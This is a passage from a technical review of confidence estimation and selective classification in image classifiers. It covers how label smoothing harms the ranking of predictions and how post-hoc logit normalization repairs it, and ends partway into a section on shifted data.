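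*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), the journal version of this work, extends the comparison to OOD detection methods and finds that many of them also make errors harder to detect. For example, a score designed to flag unfamiliar images is unlikely to flag a photograph of a beagle that the network mistakes for a basset hound, because the dog looks much like those in the training set.

### A benchmark of 523 ImageNet classifiers

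Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, evaluated 523 pretrained ImageNet classifiers from two public collections, torchvision and timm. They used the maximum softmax probability as the confidence score. For each model, they measured AUROC, calibration error and the largest coverage at which the model could reach a required accuracy, such as 95% or 99%.

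The AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, with a median of 0.85. Given one correct and one wrong prediction, a model at the bottom of this range ranks them in the wrong order 23% of the time, compared with 12% for a model at the top.

Across all 523 models, accuracy was almost unrelated to AUROC, with a rank correlation of 0.03. Within families of similar networks the relationship was often strong, but its direction varied. Among 31 vision transformers (ViTs), the correlation was 0.84. Among 15 versions of EfficientNet-V2, a family of convolutional networks, it was −0.70, so the more accurate versions tended to be worse at ranking their own predictions.

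The largest of these, EfficientNet-V2-XL, had the lowest AUROC of all the models. Its accuracy on the predictions it accepts never exceeds 95% at any coverage, even when it accepts only its most confident predictions. The best ViT reaches 95% accuracy at 80% coverage and 99% at 47% on the same ImageNet test images, so the images do not cause this limit. Cattelan and Silva later improved the ranking of EfficientNet-V2-XL without retraining it.

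Galil and colleagues compare EfficientNet-V2-XL with ViT-B/32-SAM, a smaller and less accurate transformer trained with SAM. EfficientNet-V2-XL also has the better AURC, but ViT-B/32-SAM achieves more than 95% accuracy at every coverage below 50%, which EfficientNet-V2-XL cannot do at all. ViT-B/32-SAM is therefore the better choice for a user who needs an error rate below 5% and can pass half the images to a person.

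The benchmark's results on temperature scaling also differ from the earlier evidence. Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling had little effect on ranking, and Zhu and colleagues found that it made error detection slightly worse. Even when Zhu and colleagues chose the temperature on the test set, the gain was negligible. Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling improved AUROC for most of the 523 models, often considerably.

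The difference may depend on whether the fitted temperature sharpens or softens the probabilities. In the benchmark, the models whose AUROC improved tended to have a fitted temperature below 1, which sharpens the probabilities, while temperatures above 1 tended to reduce AUROC. A fitted temperature below 1 suggests that a model is underconfident, as it might be after training on softened labels. This would fit with many of the ImageNet models having been trained on such labels, but Galil and colleagues did not break down the gains by training recipe.

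### Training recipes that include smoothing

Label smoothing became a possible explanation for the weak models when Xia and colleagues looked up how developers had trained them. They checked examples from two benchmarks, the one by Galil and colleagues and a later one by Cattelan and Silva. They found smoothing in the code for these models:

- EfficientNet and EfficientNet-V2
- DeiT, a family of vision transformers designed to train on less data
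- Swin Transformer and its second version
- ConvNeXt, a convolutional design that borrows from transformers
- various models from torchvision

All of these models appeared to rank their predictions poorly, given their accuracy. Smoothing is so common in ImageNet training that developers sometimes leave it out of their papers. Xia and colleagues cite the EfficientNet and EfficientNet-V2 papers, for which the setting appears only in the published code. A developer who chooses a model from its paper might therefore not know that it was trained on smoothed labels. The designers of recipes for the public collections also tune them for accuracy, which smoothing often improves, so they have no reason to notice a loss of ranking quality.

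This suggests that smoothing caused the poor ranking, but does not show it. Xia and colleagues did not check every model, and a list of weak models trained with smoothing is of limited use unless we know how many strong models were also trained with it. If most ImageNet recipes include smoothing, most weak models will have been trained with it, whatever the cause of their weakness.

The recipes also differ in architecture, training data, augmentation (random changes made to training images) and training length. Galil and colleagues isolated some of these factors by comparing pairs of models that differed in only one respect. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection of images, slightly lowered AUROC on average, so it might also contribute to the poor ranking of some models. Distillation improved AUROC more than any other training method they compared, even when the teacher was poor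 at ranking. Like label smoothing, distillation trains a model on soft labels, but the teacher's labels vary from image to image, while smoothing adds the same uniform share to every label. Galil and colleagues made no paired comparison for label smoothing.

Architecture may also matter. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, EfficientNet had the lowest AUROC of the six networks even with plain cross-entropy (0.902), and smoothing reduced it to 0.877.

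### Did the best models also train with smoothing?

The strongest evidence against smoothing as the main cause comes from Galil and colleagues' own attempt to explain why some ViTs ranked predictions so much better than others. They compared seven training recipes, three of which consistently produced excellent models. According to their table, all three used smoothing:

| Recipe | Smoothing as listed | CutMix | Batch size | Excellent ranking |
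|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ViT | 0.1 | no | 4,096 | yes |
| ViT with tuned augmentation | 0.1 | no | 4,096 | yes |
| ViT with SAM | 0.1 | no | 4,096 | yes |
| DeiT | 0.1 | yes | 1,024 | no |
| DeiT III | none | yes | 2,048 | no |
| DeiT III with pretraining | 0.1 | yes | 2,048 | no |
| Torchvision ViT | 0.11 | yes | 512 | no |

If the table is right, all but one of the recipes use label smoothing, and the exception is among the weaker ones, so smoothing does not separate the good recipes from the others. Galil and colleagues concluded that settings such as label smoothing did not seem to have a significant effect. The only remaining difference they identified was the batch size (the number of images the network processes before each weight update), but they doubted it could account for such a large gap.

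Xia and colleagues dispute the entries for the three best recipes because they found no confirmation in the original papers or public code that these models were trained with smoothing. This does not prove that the models were trained without it, since other papers have used smoothing without reporting it. However, the public code did show smoothing for the EfficientNet models. If the three entries are wrong, the table fits the smoothing explanation instead of contradicting it, since three of the four weaker recipes would use smoothing and none of the best ones would.

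CutMix is another possible cause. It pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels to match. In the table, it appears in all four weaker recipes and in none of the excellent ones. Galil and colleagues thought that advanced augmentation was unlikely to explain the gap, because some of the best recipes did not use it. Those recipes show that a model can rank well without such augmentation, but not whether the augmentation makes other models rank worse. CutMix softens labels, as mixup does, and might do similar damage. That would also explain how DeiT III could be weak without label smoothing.

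The table covers only seven recipes, and CutMix and batch size divide them exactly as label smoothing does, so it does not show which of the three matters. Isolating the effect of smoothing at this scale requires training the same ImageNet network with and without it while keeping the rest of the recipe fixed, as Xia and colleagues later did.

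## How uneven suppression of the max logit damages ranking, 2024 to 2025

Xia and colleagues isolated the effect of label smoothing by training the same networks several times and changing only α. They then explained their results by comparing the gradients of the smoothed and unsmoothed losses. They argue that smoothing pushes the max logit down more when a prediction is likely to be right than when it is likely to be wrong.

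### Training runs that differ only in α

Two of the networks classified ImageNet photographs: ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, and ViT-S-16, a small vision transformer. Xia and colleagues augmented the training images only with random crops and flips. They left out mixup and CutMix because these also change the labels, which would have obscured the effect of smoothing. To reach a decent accuracy without heavier augmentation, they trained every version of the transformer with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). They evaluated on 40,000 images from the ImageNet validation set and held out the other 10,000.

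The third network, DeepLabV3+, performs semantic segmentation, assigning a class such as "road" or "sidewalk" to every pixel of an image. They trained it on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. Each pixel is a separate prediction with its own confidence, so a system can abstain on some pixels and answer on others. They measured risk on 5,000 random pixels from each of 400 images and used the same pixels for every model. For overall quality they report the mean intersection over union, which is the area where prediction and truth agree on a class divided by the area that either covers, averaged over the classes.

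| | Cross-entropy | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50: error rate | 23.0% | 22.6% | 22.6% | 22.7% |
| ResNet-50: AURC × 1,000 | 65.5 | 72.5 | 76.2 | 78.9 |
| ResNet-50: coverage at 1% risk | 15.66% | 0.05% | 0.06% | 0.02% |
| ViT-S-16: error rate | 25.9% | 25.3% | 25.0% | 25.1% |
| ViT-S-16: AURC × 1,000 | 75.1 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 82.6 |
| DeepLabV3+: mean intersection over union | 71.8% | 72.2% | 72.3% | 71.7% |
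| DeepLabV3+: AURC × 1,000 | 4.9 | 7.5 | 9.3 | 9.0 |

On ImageNet, both networks made slightly fewer errors with smoothing, but their AURC rose with each increase in α. Worse ranking must be the cause, since fewer errors alone would lower the AURC. For ResNet-50, the excess over the best possible AURC at its error rate grew from about 37 to 51 on the table's scale. On Cityscapes, the AURC nearly doubled at α = 0.2, then dipped slightly at 0.3.

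The coverage at 1% risk shows the harm more clearly. With cross-entropy, ResNet-50 can classify about 6,260 of the 40,000 images while keeping its error rate at 1%. With smoothing, it can classify only about 20, 24 and 8 images at the three values of α. One error among fewer than 100 predictions exceeds 1%, so these predictions must all be correct and the next most confident one must be wrong. A mislabelled test image could explain that first error, but not why the risk stays above 1% at every higher coverage. For example, more than 10 of the smoothed model's 1,000 most confident predictions are wrong.

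A developer who looks only at summary numbers could easily miss this damage. At α = 0.1, ResNet-50's AURC rises by about 11% and its error rate falls, but it loses almost all of its coverage at 1% risk. The risk-coverage curves also cross. Near full coverage, the smoothed models have slightly lower risk because they make fewer errors overall, but as coverage falls, their risk soon exceeds that of the cross-entropy model.

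Individual errors show the same pattern. In one Cityscapes scene, both the cross-entropy model and the model with α = 0.2 label part of the sidewalk as road. This error is among the smoothed model's most confident predictions, while the cross-entropy model is much less confident about the region. On ImageNet, both versions of ResNet-50 classify a picture of mashed potato as meat loaf. About 74% of the cross-entropy model's predictions are more confident than this one, but only about 11% of the smoothed model's are. A system that accepted only the most confident 20% of predictions would therefore reject the cross-entropy model's error and accept the smoothed model's. Xia and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common such errors are.

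Xia and colleagues call the smoothed models overconfident on such errors only in the sense that the models' confidence is too high relative to their confidence in other predictions. The predicted probability may well be lower than the cross-entropy model's.

The first version of *Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification and How to Fix It* reported the harm in March 2024. The final version, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, reports the same harm in models retrained with different random seeds and data splits. However, it gives one figure for each setting, with no measure of variation between runs, so small differences such as the dip on Cityscapes may be noise.

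These runs provide the comparison that the benchmark of 523 ImageNet classifiers lacked. They show that smoothing alone can damage a large classifier's ranking, but not how much of the variation among the public models smoothing explains. The size of the harm also depends on the network. In the transformer, α = 0.1 raised the AURC only from 75.1 to 76.8. An effect this small would be compatible with excellent ranking, even if Galil and colleagues' disputed entry for the ViT with SAM is right. SAM may have limited the harm here, since combining it with weight averaging improved ranking in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. But every version of ViT-S-16 used SAM, so its contribution is unknown.

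### Smaller datasets and other confidence scores

The harm was at least as large on small images. For a 100-layer DenseNet on CIFAR-100, the AURC × 1,000 rose from 62.3 with cross-entropy to 79.2, 82.6 and 101.7 with label smoothing at the three values of α. The error rate here rose from 23.0% to between 23.4% and 23.8%, which is too little to explain more than a fraction of the increase in AURC.

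Xia and colleagues also tested binary classification. They trained small networks on two tabular datasets, one about bank marketing and one about online shoppers' intentions, and a recurrent network on IMDB film reviews. They set α to 0.6, which gives targets of 0.7 and 0.3.

| Dataset | Error rate: cross-entropy | Error rate: smoothing | AURC × 1,000: cross-entropy | AURC × 1,000: smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
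| Bank marketing | 9.9% | 9.2% | 16.5 | 21.1 |
| Online shoppers | 11.3% | 11.5% | 29.8 | 35.6 |
| IMDB reviews | 12.7% | 12.2% | 38.2 | 45.0 |

The AURC rose by 18% to 28%, similar to the 20% rise for ResNet-50 at α = 0.3, but α was twice as large here. Xia and colleagues describe the effect on tabular data as less pronounced. They suggest that simple data are easier to fit, which would leave less room for the uneven suppression they propose. They trained on only 20% of the rows to make fitting harder. They also warn that the small number of errors makes these risk-coverage curves imprecise and that another training run might give different results, so these tests do more to extend the evidence to tabular data than to strengthen it.

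Label smoothing also degrades other confidence scores computed from the softmax probabilities. On ImageNet, Xia and colleagues tested two alternatives to the maximum softmax probability. One was the entropy of the output distribution, −Σ p_k log p_k, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability. The other, DOCTOR, uses the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities, which is high in the same situation. Smoothing with α = 0.3 worsened the AURC × 1,000 of ResNet-50 from 67.9 to 95.8 for entropy and from 65.7 to 80.6 for DOCTOR. The increase for entropy was larger than for the maximum softmax probability, which went from 65.5 to 78.9.

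They also tested energy, a popular score for OOD detection. Energy is the logarithm of Σ exp(z_k), so it depends mostly on the max logit. Even without smoothing, it was much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AURC × 1,000 of 112.3. Smoothing with α = 0.2 raised this to 129.6.

### The difference between the two gradients

The explanation begins with how each loss changes the logits during training. Since log p_k = z_k − log Σ_j exp(z_j) and the targets sum to 1, the cross-entropy against a target distribution q equals

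loss = log Σ_j exp(z_j) − Σ_k q_k z_k

The derivative of the first term with respect to z_k is the softmax probability p_k, and the derivative of the second is −q_k. The gradient on each logit is therefore the predicted probability minus the target:

∂loss/∂z_k = p_k − q_k

Training moves against the gradient. It raises a logit whose probability is below the target and lowers one whose probability is above it.

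Now let π_k be the true probability that an input belongs to class k. Some photographs are ambiguous, so this need not be 0 or 1. Averaged over the labels that such an input could carry, the gradients are

cross-entropy: p_k − π_k

label smoothing: p_k − [(1 − α)π_k + α/K]

Xia and colleagues subtract the first from the second, which removes the model's own prediction p_k:

difference: α π_k − α/K

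They call this the suppression gradient. Where it is positive, smoothing pushes the logit down relative to cross-entropy, or raises it less. For the predicted class, which has the largest logit, the true probability is 1 minus the probability of error, P_error. So on the max logit the difference is

α(1 − P_error) − α/K

With α = 0.1 and K = 1000, a prediction with a 5% chance of being wrong has a suppression of 0.1 × 0.95 − 0.0001 = 0.0949, while one with a 60% chance has a suppression of 0.1 × 0.40 − 0.0001 = 0.0399, less than half as much. The α/K term is the same for every logit, so it doesn't affect the softmax. The remaining term, α(1 − P_error), shrinks as an error becomes more likely. It is also proportional to α, which Xia and colleagues offer as the reason stronger smoothing does more harm.

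Real training uses labels instead of true probabilities. With a one-hot label, the true probability in the formula becomes 1 if the prediction matches the label and 0 if it does not, which leaves only two possible values:

prediction right: α − α/K = 0.0999

prediction wrong: −α/K = −0.0001

Smoothing pushes the max logit down when the network is right on a training image and barely changes it when the network is wrong. The two versions agree on average, since the average downward push for an input with a 5% chance of error is 0.95 × 0.0999 − 0.05 × 0.0001, which is again 0.0949.

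The softmax depends only on gaps between logits, so the other logits matter too. Suppose a network classifies a photograph labeled "basset hound" as "beagle". Smoothing hardly changes the gradient on the beagle logit, but it lowers the target for "basset hound" from 1 to 0.9001, which weakens the upward push on the basset hound logit. The gap between the two therefore closes more slowly than with cross-entropy. When the prediction is correct, smoothing instead limits the gap between the top logit and the others, so the max logit alone understates how differently smoothing treats right and wrong predictions. MaxSup, a later training method, starts from a decomposition of the smoothed loss that separates the same two cases.

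### Why the order changes only when the fit is uneven

A network that fits the data perfectly keeps its ranking despite the uneven suppression. Switching from cross-entropy to smoothing would lower its confidence on the two predictions above from 0.95 to 0.8551 and from 0.40 to 0.3601, so the more reliable prediction would still rank higher. These drops of 0.0949 and 0.0399 equal the two values of the suppression gradient.

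The ranking of predictions can change when the network's confidence does not match the true probability of being correct. The suppression depends on P_error, not on the network's current confidence, so two predictions with the same confidence can be suppressed by different amounts. Suppose the network has a confidence of 0.5 on two images, but one prediction is right with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.2. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the suppression is 0.0899 on the first max logit and 0.0199 on the second. If the two max logits start out equal, smoothing lowers the one for the more reliable prediction more.

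At high confidence, uneven suppression can rank errors above correct predictions. Suppose a cross-entropy model fits one image well and predicts its class with a confidence of 0.95, which is also the true probability that the prediction is right. It fits a second image poorly and makes a wrong prediction with a confidence of 0.90, so the correct prediction ranks higher. Smoothing with α = 0.1 lowers the target for the first prediction to about 0.855. The second prediction's true probability of being right is close to zero, so smoothing barely suppresses its max logit, and its confidence may stay at 0.90. The wrong prediction then ranks above the correct one. The numbers are hypothetical, and other training effects could also move the second prediction, but the example shows how smoothing can lower average confidence and still put an error at the top of the ranking.

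The same reasoning may explain why coverage falls most at strict risk limits. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the target for the correct class is only 0.9001, even for an unambiguous image. If many correct predictions gather near that value, an error with a confidence of 0.93 outranks all of them. A model trained with ordinary cross-entropy can assign its clearest cases confidences much closer to 1, so the same error would rank below them. This would fit the loss of nearly all coverage at 1% risk, where a few errors among the most confident predictions are enough to exceed the limit.

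Xia and colleagues' argument therefore depends on the network fitting some regions of the data better than others. Rabanser and Papernot give a general reason why fit affects ranking. They bound the gap between a selective classifier and the ideal ordering by a sum of error terms, with separate terms for how well the classifier approximates the best possible one and for how badly its score orders the inputs. They note that when the score is the maximum softmax probability, a closer fit to the true class probabilities also tends to reduce the ordering error. This applies with or without smoothing, so a poor fit can already damage the ranking under cross-entropy. Xia and colleagues add a reason why smoothing would make it worse.

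### Max logits at equal confidence

If smoothing suppresses the max logit less on likely errors, the trained network's logits should show some trace of this. To check, Xia and colleagues compared correct and wrong predictions with the same maximum softmax probability. The two groups had roughly similar max logits in the cross-entropy ResNet-50, but the wrong predictions had higher max logits in the version smoothed with α = 0.2. The transformer, the segmentation network and the DenseNet showed the same pattern under smoothing, though in the transformer and the segmentation network it was less obvious overall than among confident predictions, where it was clear.

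Two predictions can have the same confidence but different max logits because softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. A prediction with a top logit of 8 and the other 999 logits at 0 has a confidence of about 0.75, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the other 999 classes. A prediction with a top logit of 10, a runner-up at 8.75 and the other 998 logits at 0 has about the same confidence, but most of the remaining probability belongs to the runner-up. Xia and colleagues found that the average logit of their smoothed ResNet-50 was almost exactly zero, so a higher max logit at the same confidence generally means that a few competing logits are higher too.

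We would expect this pattern from the suppression gradient, and its near absence from the cross-entropy ResNet-50 links it to smoothing. The comparison shows that a smoothed network's max logit contains information about errors that the softmax discards, and logit normalization uses this information to repair the ranking. The comparison does not itself show the damage to the ranking, because it holds softmax confidence equal, so neither group ranks above the other.

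The geometry of the clusters could also explain the pattern. Müller and colleagues found that smoothing trains a network to keep all the wrong logits equally far below the correct one. A correctly classified image might therefore have evenly low wrong logits, as in the first example, while a misclassified image lying between two classes has two high logits, which would produce a similar difference in max logits. The two explanations are compatible, since both follow from the smoothed targets, but the plots do not establish that unequal suppression during training is the cause.

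### Photographs mixed with sketches

Adding images that the network is likely to fit badly tests uneven fit more directly. Xia and colleagues combined the 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, which covers the same 1,000 classes. The networks had trained only on ImageNet photographs. Because every drawing still has a correct class, this tests selective classification on shifted data, not OOD detection.

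They then let each network answer on the 10% of the combined set where it was most confident, which is 9,088 images. The results for ResNet-50 were:

| | Cross-entropy | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs accepted | 7,940 | 7,422 | 6,808 | 6,726 |
| Errors on photographs | 94 | 174 | 225 | 258 |
| Sketches accepted | 1,148 | 1,666 | 2,280 | 2,362 |
| Errors on sketches | 74 | 296 | 549 | 647 |
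| All errors | 168 | 470 | 774 | 905 |
| Risk | 1.8% | 5.2% | 8.5% | 10.0% |

At the same coverage, the smoothed models accepted about three to five times as many errors. Lower overall accuracy cannot explain this, because smoothing slightly reduced the error rate on the combined set, from 52.6% to 51.9% at α = 0.3.

Total errors rose by 737 between cross-entropy and α = 0.3, and 573 of the additional errors were on sketches. The smoothed network accepted about twice as many sketches and misclassified 27.4% of those it accepted, compared with 6.4% for the cross-entropy network. So it ranked sketches as a group too high and also became worse at picking out the sketches it could classify. Errors on photographs rose as well, even though the network accepted fewer photographs.

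ViT-S-16 followed the same pattern with fewer errors. At 10% coverage, it made 125 errors among its 9,088 accepted predictions with cross-entropy, and 260, 357 and 548 at the three values of α. Its AURC × 1,000 still improved slightly, from 264.6 with cross-entropy to 263.2 at α = 0.1, even though those errors more than doubled. On a set where the network misclassifies more than half of all images, small gains at high coverage can cancel out a large loss among the most confident predictions.

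This is strong evidence that smoothing raises the rank of errors on data unlike the training set, but weaker evidence for the gradient argument. That argument is about inputs the network fits poorly during training, and the network never trained on these sketches, so they produced no gradients. Using them to test the argument requires assuming that networks treat inputs in an unfamiliar style as they treat poorly fitted training images, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the gradients.

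### How far the gradient argument reaches

The suppression gradient compares the two losses at the same weights and input, but the two networks no longer share weights after the first of many thousands of training steps. When smoothing lowers a confident logit, its softmax probability also falls, so the next gradient pushes the logit down less or even pushes it up. The final confidence is therefore not the sum of the suppressions during training. The clearest example is a perfectly fitted network, which is subject to the same uneven gradient but keeps its ranking. The formula does not predict any harm without an account of where networks fit badly and how that misfit persists to the end of training.

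The formula doesn't predict the size of the harm either, only its direction. Suppression is proportional to α, but as α increased in three steps of 0.1, the AURC × 1,000 of ResNet-50 rose by 7.0, then 3.7, then 2.7. This is consistent with the argument, because AURC depends on how many pairs of predictions change places, not on how far each prediction moves.

A harder problem arises for networks that learn almost all of their training labels. The argument from true probabilities assumes that the training loss approximates the loss over the whole distribution. Xia and colleagues state this assumption and offer a one-hot version that leads to the same conclusion. But the one-hot version distinguishes only between right and wrong predictions on training images. Once a network classifies nearly all of these images correctly, as Guo and colleagues supposed in their explanation of overconfidence,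 nearly every max logit is suppressed by the same 0.0999, however ambiguous the image is. That leaves very little unevenness to damage the ranking.

The argument could still hold for such a network if the damage happens earlier, while many training predictions are wrong, and later training does not undo it. The few images the network never learns may also strongly influence how it treats similar new images. Recording the confidence of individual training images throughout a run, with and without smoothing, would help to distinguish these possibilities, but Xia and colleagues' experiments all use evaluation data. The lack of training-set measurements matters most for the small-image results, because the 100-layer DenseNet showed one of the largest increases in AURC, and networks of that kind can often fit most of CIFAR-100's training labels.

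The step from training data to new data is also observed rather than derived. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed gradients on training data but measured harm on unseen data, and they take the agreement between the two as a sign that the effect generalizes. The same harm appears in convolutional networks, a transformer, a recurrent network and simple tabular models, which share little apart from the loss. This supports their view and makes the loss a more likely explanation than any particular architecture, although other effects of the same loss, such as tighter clusters, would explain the result equally well.

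Lee and Cheon left open why smoothing should lower confidence less on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. Uneven suppression may explain this, if networks respond to unfamiliar inputs as they do to training images they fit poorly. Smoothing would then lower confidence on clear, familiar images and leave it high on some unfamiliar ones. The sketches followed this pattern, and their share of accepted images rose from about 13% with cross-entropy to about 26% at α = 0.3. But the sketches belong to the training classes, and Xia and colleagues left the effect of smoothing on OOD detection to future work.

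## Repairing confidence after training with logit normalization, 2023 to 2025

Developers can often improve how well a classifier's confidence score ranks its predictions without retraining the network. Cattelan and Silva published a method for this in 2023, before Xia and colleagues isolated label smoothing as a cause of poor ranking, and presented it at the machine learning conference UAI in 2024. Galil and colleagues had found that some very accurate ImageNet classifiers rank their own predictions poorly. Cattelan and Silva asked whether a different score, computed from the same logits, would rank them better. Changing the score changes the number compared with the threshold but leaves the network and its predicted classes the same.

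### From logits to a normalized score

Logit normalization turns the K logits for one input into a confidence score in three steps:

1. Subtract the mean of the logits from each of them, so that they average zero.
2. Compute the p-norm of the result by raising the absolute value of each logit to the power p, adding these up and taking the p-th root.
3. Divide the largest logit by this norm.

Writing μ for the mean logit, the score is

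score = (z_max − μ) / (Σ_k |z_k − μ|^p)^(1/p)

The score lies between 0 and 1 but is not a probability. It is close to 1 when the top logit accounts for nearly all of the norm, and lower when other logits are also far from zero. A larger p reduces the influence of these other logits. A logit half as large as the top one adds a quarter as much to the sum at p = 2, but only 1/32 as much at p = 5. Multiplying all the logits by the same constant does not change the score, so there is no temperature to tune.

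To choose p, Cattelan and Silva try the whole numbers from 0 to 10 on hold-out data and keep the one with the lowest AURC. They optimize the AURC directly instead of a substitute such as the likelihood of the labels, because a better likelihood does not necessarily mean a better ranking. If no value of p improves on the maximum softmax probability, they use that probability as the score. This fallback would guarantee that the method never makes the ranking worse if hold-out data were unlimited, but in a finite sample a small apparent improvement could be due to chance.

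The idea for post-hoc logit normalization came from training-time logit normalization, which controls the size of the logits while the network learns. The post-hoc version needs only a trained model's outputs and some labelled examples.

### Normalized AURC

AURC is hard to compare across models with different error rates. An AURC of 0.05 is the best possible for a classifier that is wrong about 30% of the time, but no better than random ranking for one that is wrong 5% of the time. Cattelan and Silva therefore rescale it:

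normalized AURC = (AURC − best possible AURC) / (error rate − best possible AURC)

Random confidence gives an expected AURC equal to the error rate, so normalized AURC is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one. It can exceed 1 when the ranking is worse than random. AUROC also separates ranking from accuracy, but a change that raises AUROC can worsen AURC. For a given classifier, normalized AURC always moves in the same direction as AURC, so it suits a method tuned for selective classification.

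For example, EfficientNet-V2-XL has an error rate of 14.4% and an AURC of 0.0697 with the maximum softmax probability. The best possible AURC at that error rate is about 0.0110. The normalized value is therefore (0.0697 − 0.0110) / (0.1444 − 0.0110), or 0.44, so the ranking is 44% of the way from perfect to random.

### Results for 84 ImageNet classifiers

Cattelan and Silva tested 84 pretrained classifiers, mostly from torchvision, with some of the timm models that Galil and colleagues had highlighted. They repeated each experiment on ten random splits of the ImageNet validation set, using 5,000 images for tuning and 45,000 for testing. Besides logit normalization, they tested more than 20 combinations of a confidence score and a logit transformation. The table gives the normalized AURC of two classifiers under the most informative of these. The last column is the average reduction in normalized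 AURC across all 84 classifiers, counting any reduction below 0.01 as zero.

| Confidence score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 | Average reduction, 84 classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.440 | 0.184 | – |
| The same, temperature tuned for likelihood | 0.351 | 0.185 | 0.037 |
| The same, temperature tuned for AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 | 0.058 |
| Gap between the top two logits | 0.194 | 0.205 | 0.055 |
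| Max logit, not normalized | 0.768 | 0.338 | 0 |
| Maximum softmax probability of normalized logits | 0.173 | 0.184 | 0.068 |
| Logit normalization | 0.169 | 0.202 | 0.069 |

Logit normalization reduced EfficientNet-V2-XL's normalized AURC by 62%, from 0.440 to 0.169, and raised its AUROC from 0.773 to 0.874. Before, the model could not get its risk below 5% at any coverage. Afterward, it could classify 55.3% of the images with an error rate of 2%. This makes it a better choice under strict risk limits than ViT-B/32-SAM, a less accurate transformer that was previously preferable but reaches 2% risk at only 36.2% coverage. The best vision transformer in the benchmark still does better, with 61.9% coverage at the same risk.

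The fallback is necessary for models such as VGG16, an older and less accurate convolutional network. Its maximum softmax probability already ranked predictions well, and logit normalization worsened its normalized AURC from 0.184 to 0.202. The other scores were no more than negligibly better than the maximum softmax probability.

Post-hoc methods considerably reduced the normalized AURC for 58 of the 84 classifiers. For the other 26, the maximum softmax probability was already about as good as any alternative. Cattelan and Silva found that the better methods tended to help the same models, which suggests that these methods correct a shared defect.

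Architecture alone does not determine which group a model falls into. MNASNet is a family of small networks for mobile phones whose versions differ in layer width. The version with width 1.0 had a normalized AURC of 0.183 and gained nothing from logit normalization. The version with width 1.3 was more accurate but started at 0.327, and normalization lowered this to 0.183. Such a modest change in width seems unlikely to cause this difference. The training recipe is a more plausible explanation, although the results do not show which part of it matters.

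The results also bear on whether developers trained the best vision transformers with label smoothing. Galil and colleagues listed it in the recipes for three groups of these ViTs, but Xia and colleagues could not confirm this. Cattelan and Silva's tests included ViT-L/16-384 and two ViTs trained with SAM from these groups. Normalization did not improve any of the three, so the method fell back to the maximum softmax probability. The torchvision version of ViT-B/32, whose recipe does include smoothing, improved from 0.228 to 0.172. We would expect these results if the disputed entries are wrong. However, smoothing did little harm to the ViT that Xia and colleagues trained with SAM at α = 0.1, so a lack of improvement is only weak evidence that a model's developers did not use smoothing.

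After tuning, the rank correlation between accuracy and AURC was almost 1. Cattelan and Silva conclude that accuracy then almost entirely determines selective performance, so developers no longer have to trade one for the other. The correlation is somewhat inflated, because AURC depends on the error rate and would vary with accuracy even if all models ranked their predictions equally well. The stronger evidence is that normalized AURC became much more similar across models and that coverage at a required accuracy also closely followed overall accuracy.

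### How much tuning data is needed

Logit normalization needs little hold-out data because the data is used only to choose among a few values of p. On ImageNet, fewer than 500 labelled images, or less than one for every two classes, were enough to come close to the best achievable result. On CIFAR-100, fewer than 100 images were enough.

When the tuning set shrank from 5,000 images to 500, logit normalization's average reduction across the 84 classifiers fell only from 0.069 to 0.067. For a temperature tuned for AURC, it fell from 0.058 to 0.052. Taking the softmax of the normalized logits requires choosing both p and a temperature, and its average reduction fell from 0.068 to 0.058. This version nearly matches logit normalization with 5,000 images, so its disadvantage is mainly that it needs more tuning data.

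The exact value of p matters little within a certain range. Fixing p at 5 or 6 for every model gave an average reduction of 0.068, almost the same as tuning it for each model. Fixing it at 2, which gives the ordinary Euclidean length, produced a reduction of only 0.015. These averages count only improvements, so a developer would still need labelled data to check whether a model should use the fallback, even with p fixed.

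### Simpler scores that do nearly as well

On EfficientNet-V2-XL, much simpler methods achieve most of the gain from logit normalization without dividing by a norm. Tuning a single temperature for AURC reduced the model's normalized AURC to 0.196, about 90% of the improvement from logit normalization. Using the gap between the top two logits as the confidence score gave 0.194 without any tuning. On average, however, logit normalization still did better than both.

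The usual temperature, tuned for likelihood, achieved only a third of the improvement, but it was much better at calibration, which is its purpose. It cut the models' average calibration error from 0.131 to 0.030, while the temperature tuned for AURC left it at 0.104 and the softmax of the normalized logits left it at 0.108. A developer who wants both a good ranking and meaningful probabilities may therefore need to compute a separate number for each from the same logits.

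Temperature scaling can improve selective classification by a large amount when a model starts with a bad ranking and the developer tunes for the right measure, as with EfficientNet-V2-XL, although Rabanser and Papernot describe the gains as small. Cattelan and Silva found that the best temperatures for selective classification were generally between 0 and 1, which sharpen the probabilities. Galil and colleagues also found that temperatures below 1 tended to improve AUROC.

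The gap between the top two logits also has some theoretical support. According to *Know When to Abstain* (2025), the gap is an optimal score whenever the maximum softmax probability is, provided that all classes below the second have negligible probability compared with the second. Under that condition, the maximum softmax probability is about 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)), which increases with the gap, so both scores give the same ranking.

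Label smoothing trains a network to violate this condition. With 1,000 classes and α = 0.1, a network that matched the target for an unambiguous image would give the second class a probability of 0.0001 and the 998 classes below it a total of 0.0998. The maximum softmax probability of a smoothed network can therefore depend heavily on classes that the gap leaves out, and the two scores can rank predictions quite differently. The theorem doesn't show which score is better in that case. In the experiments, the gap was much better for EfficientNet-V2-XL and somewhat worse for VGG16.

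### Performance on shifted data

A score tuned on familiar images might stop working when the data change. Cattelan and Silva tested this on ImageNetV2, a new test set collected using ImageNet's original procedure, and ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. They still chose p on clean images from the original set.

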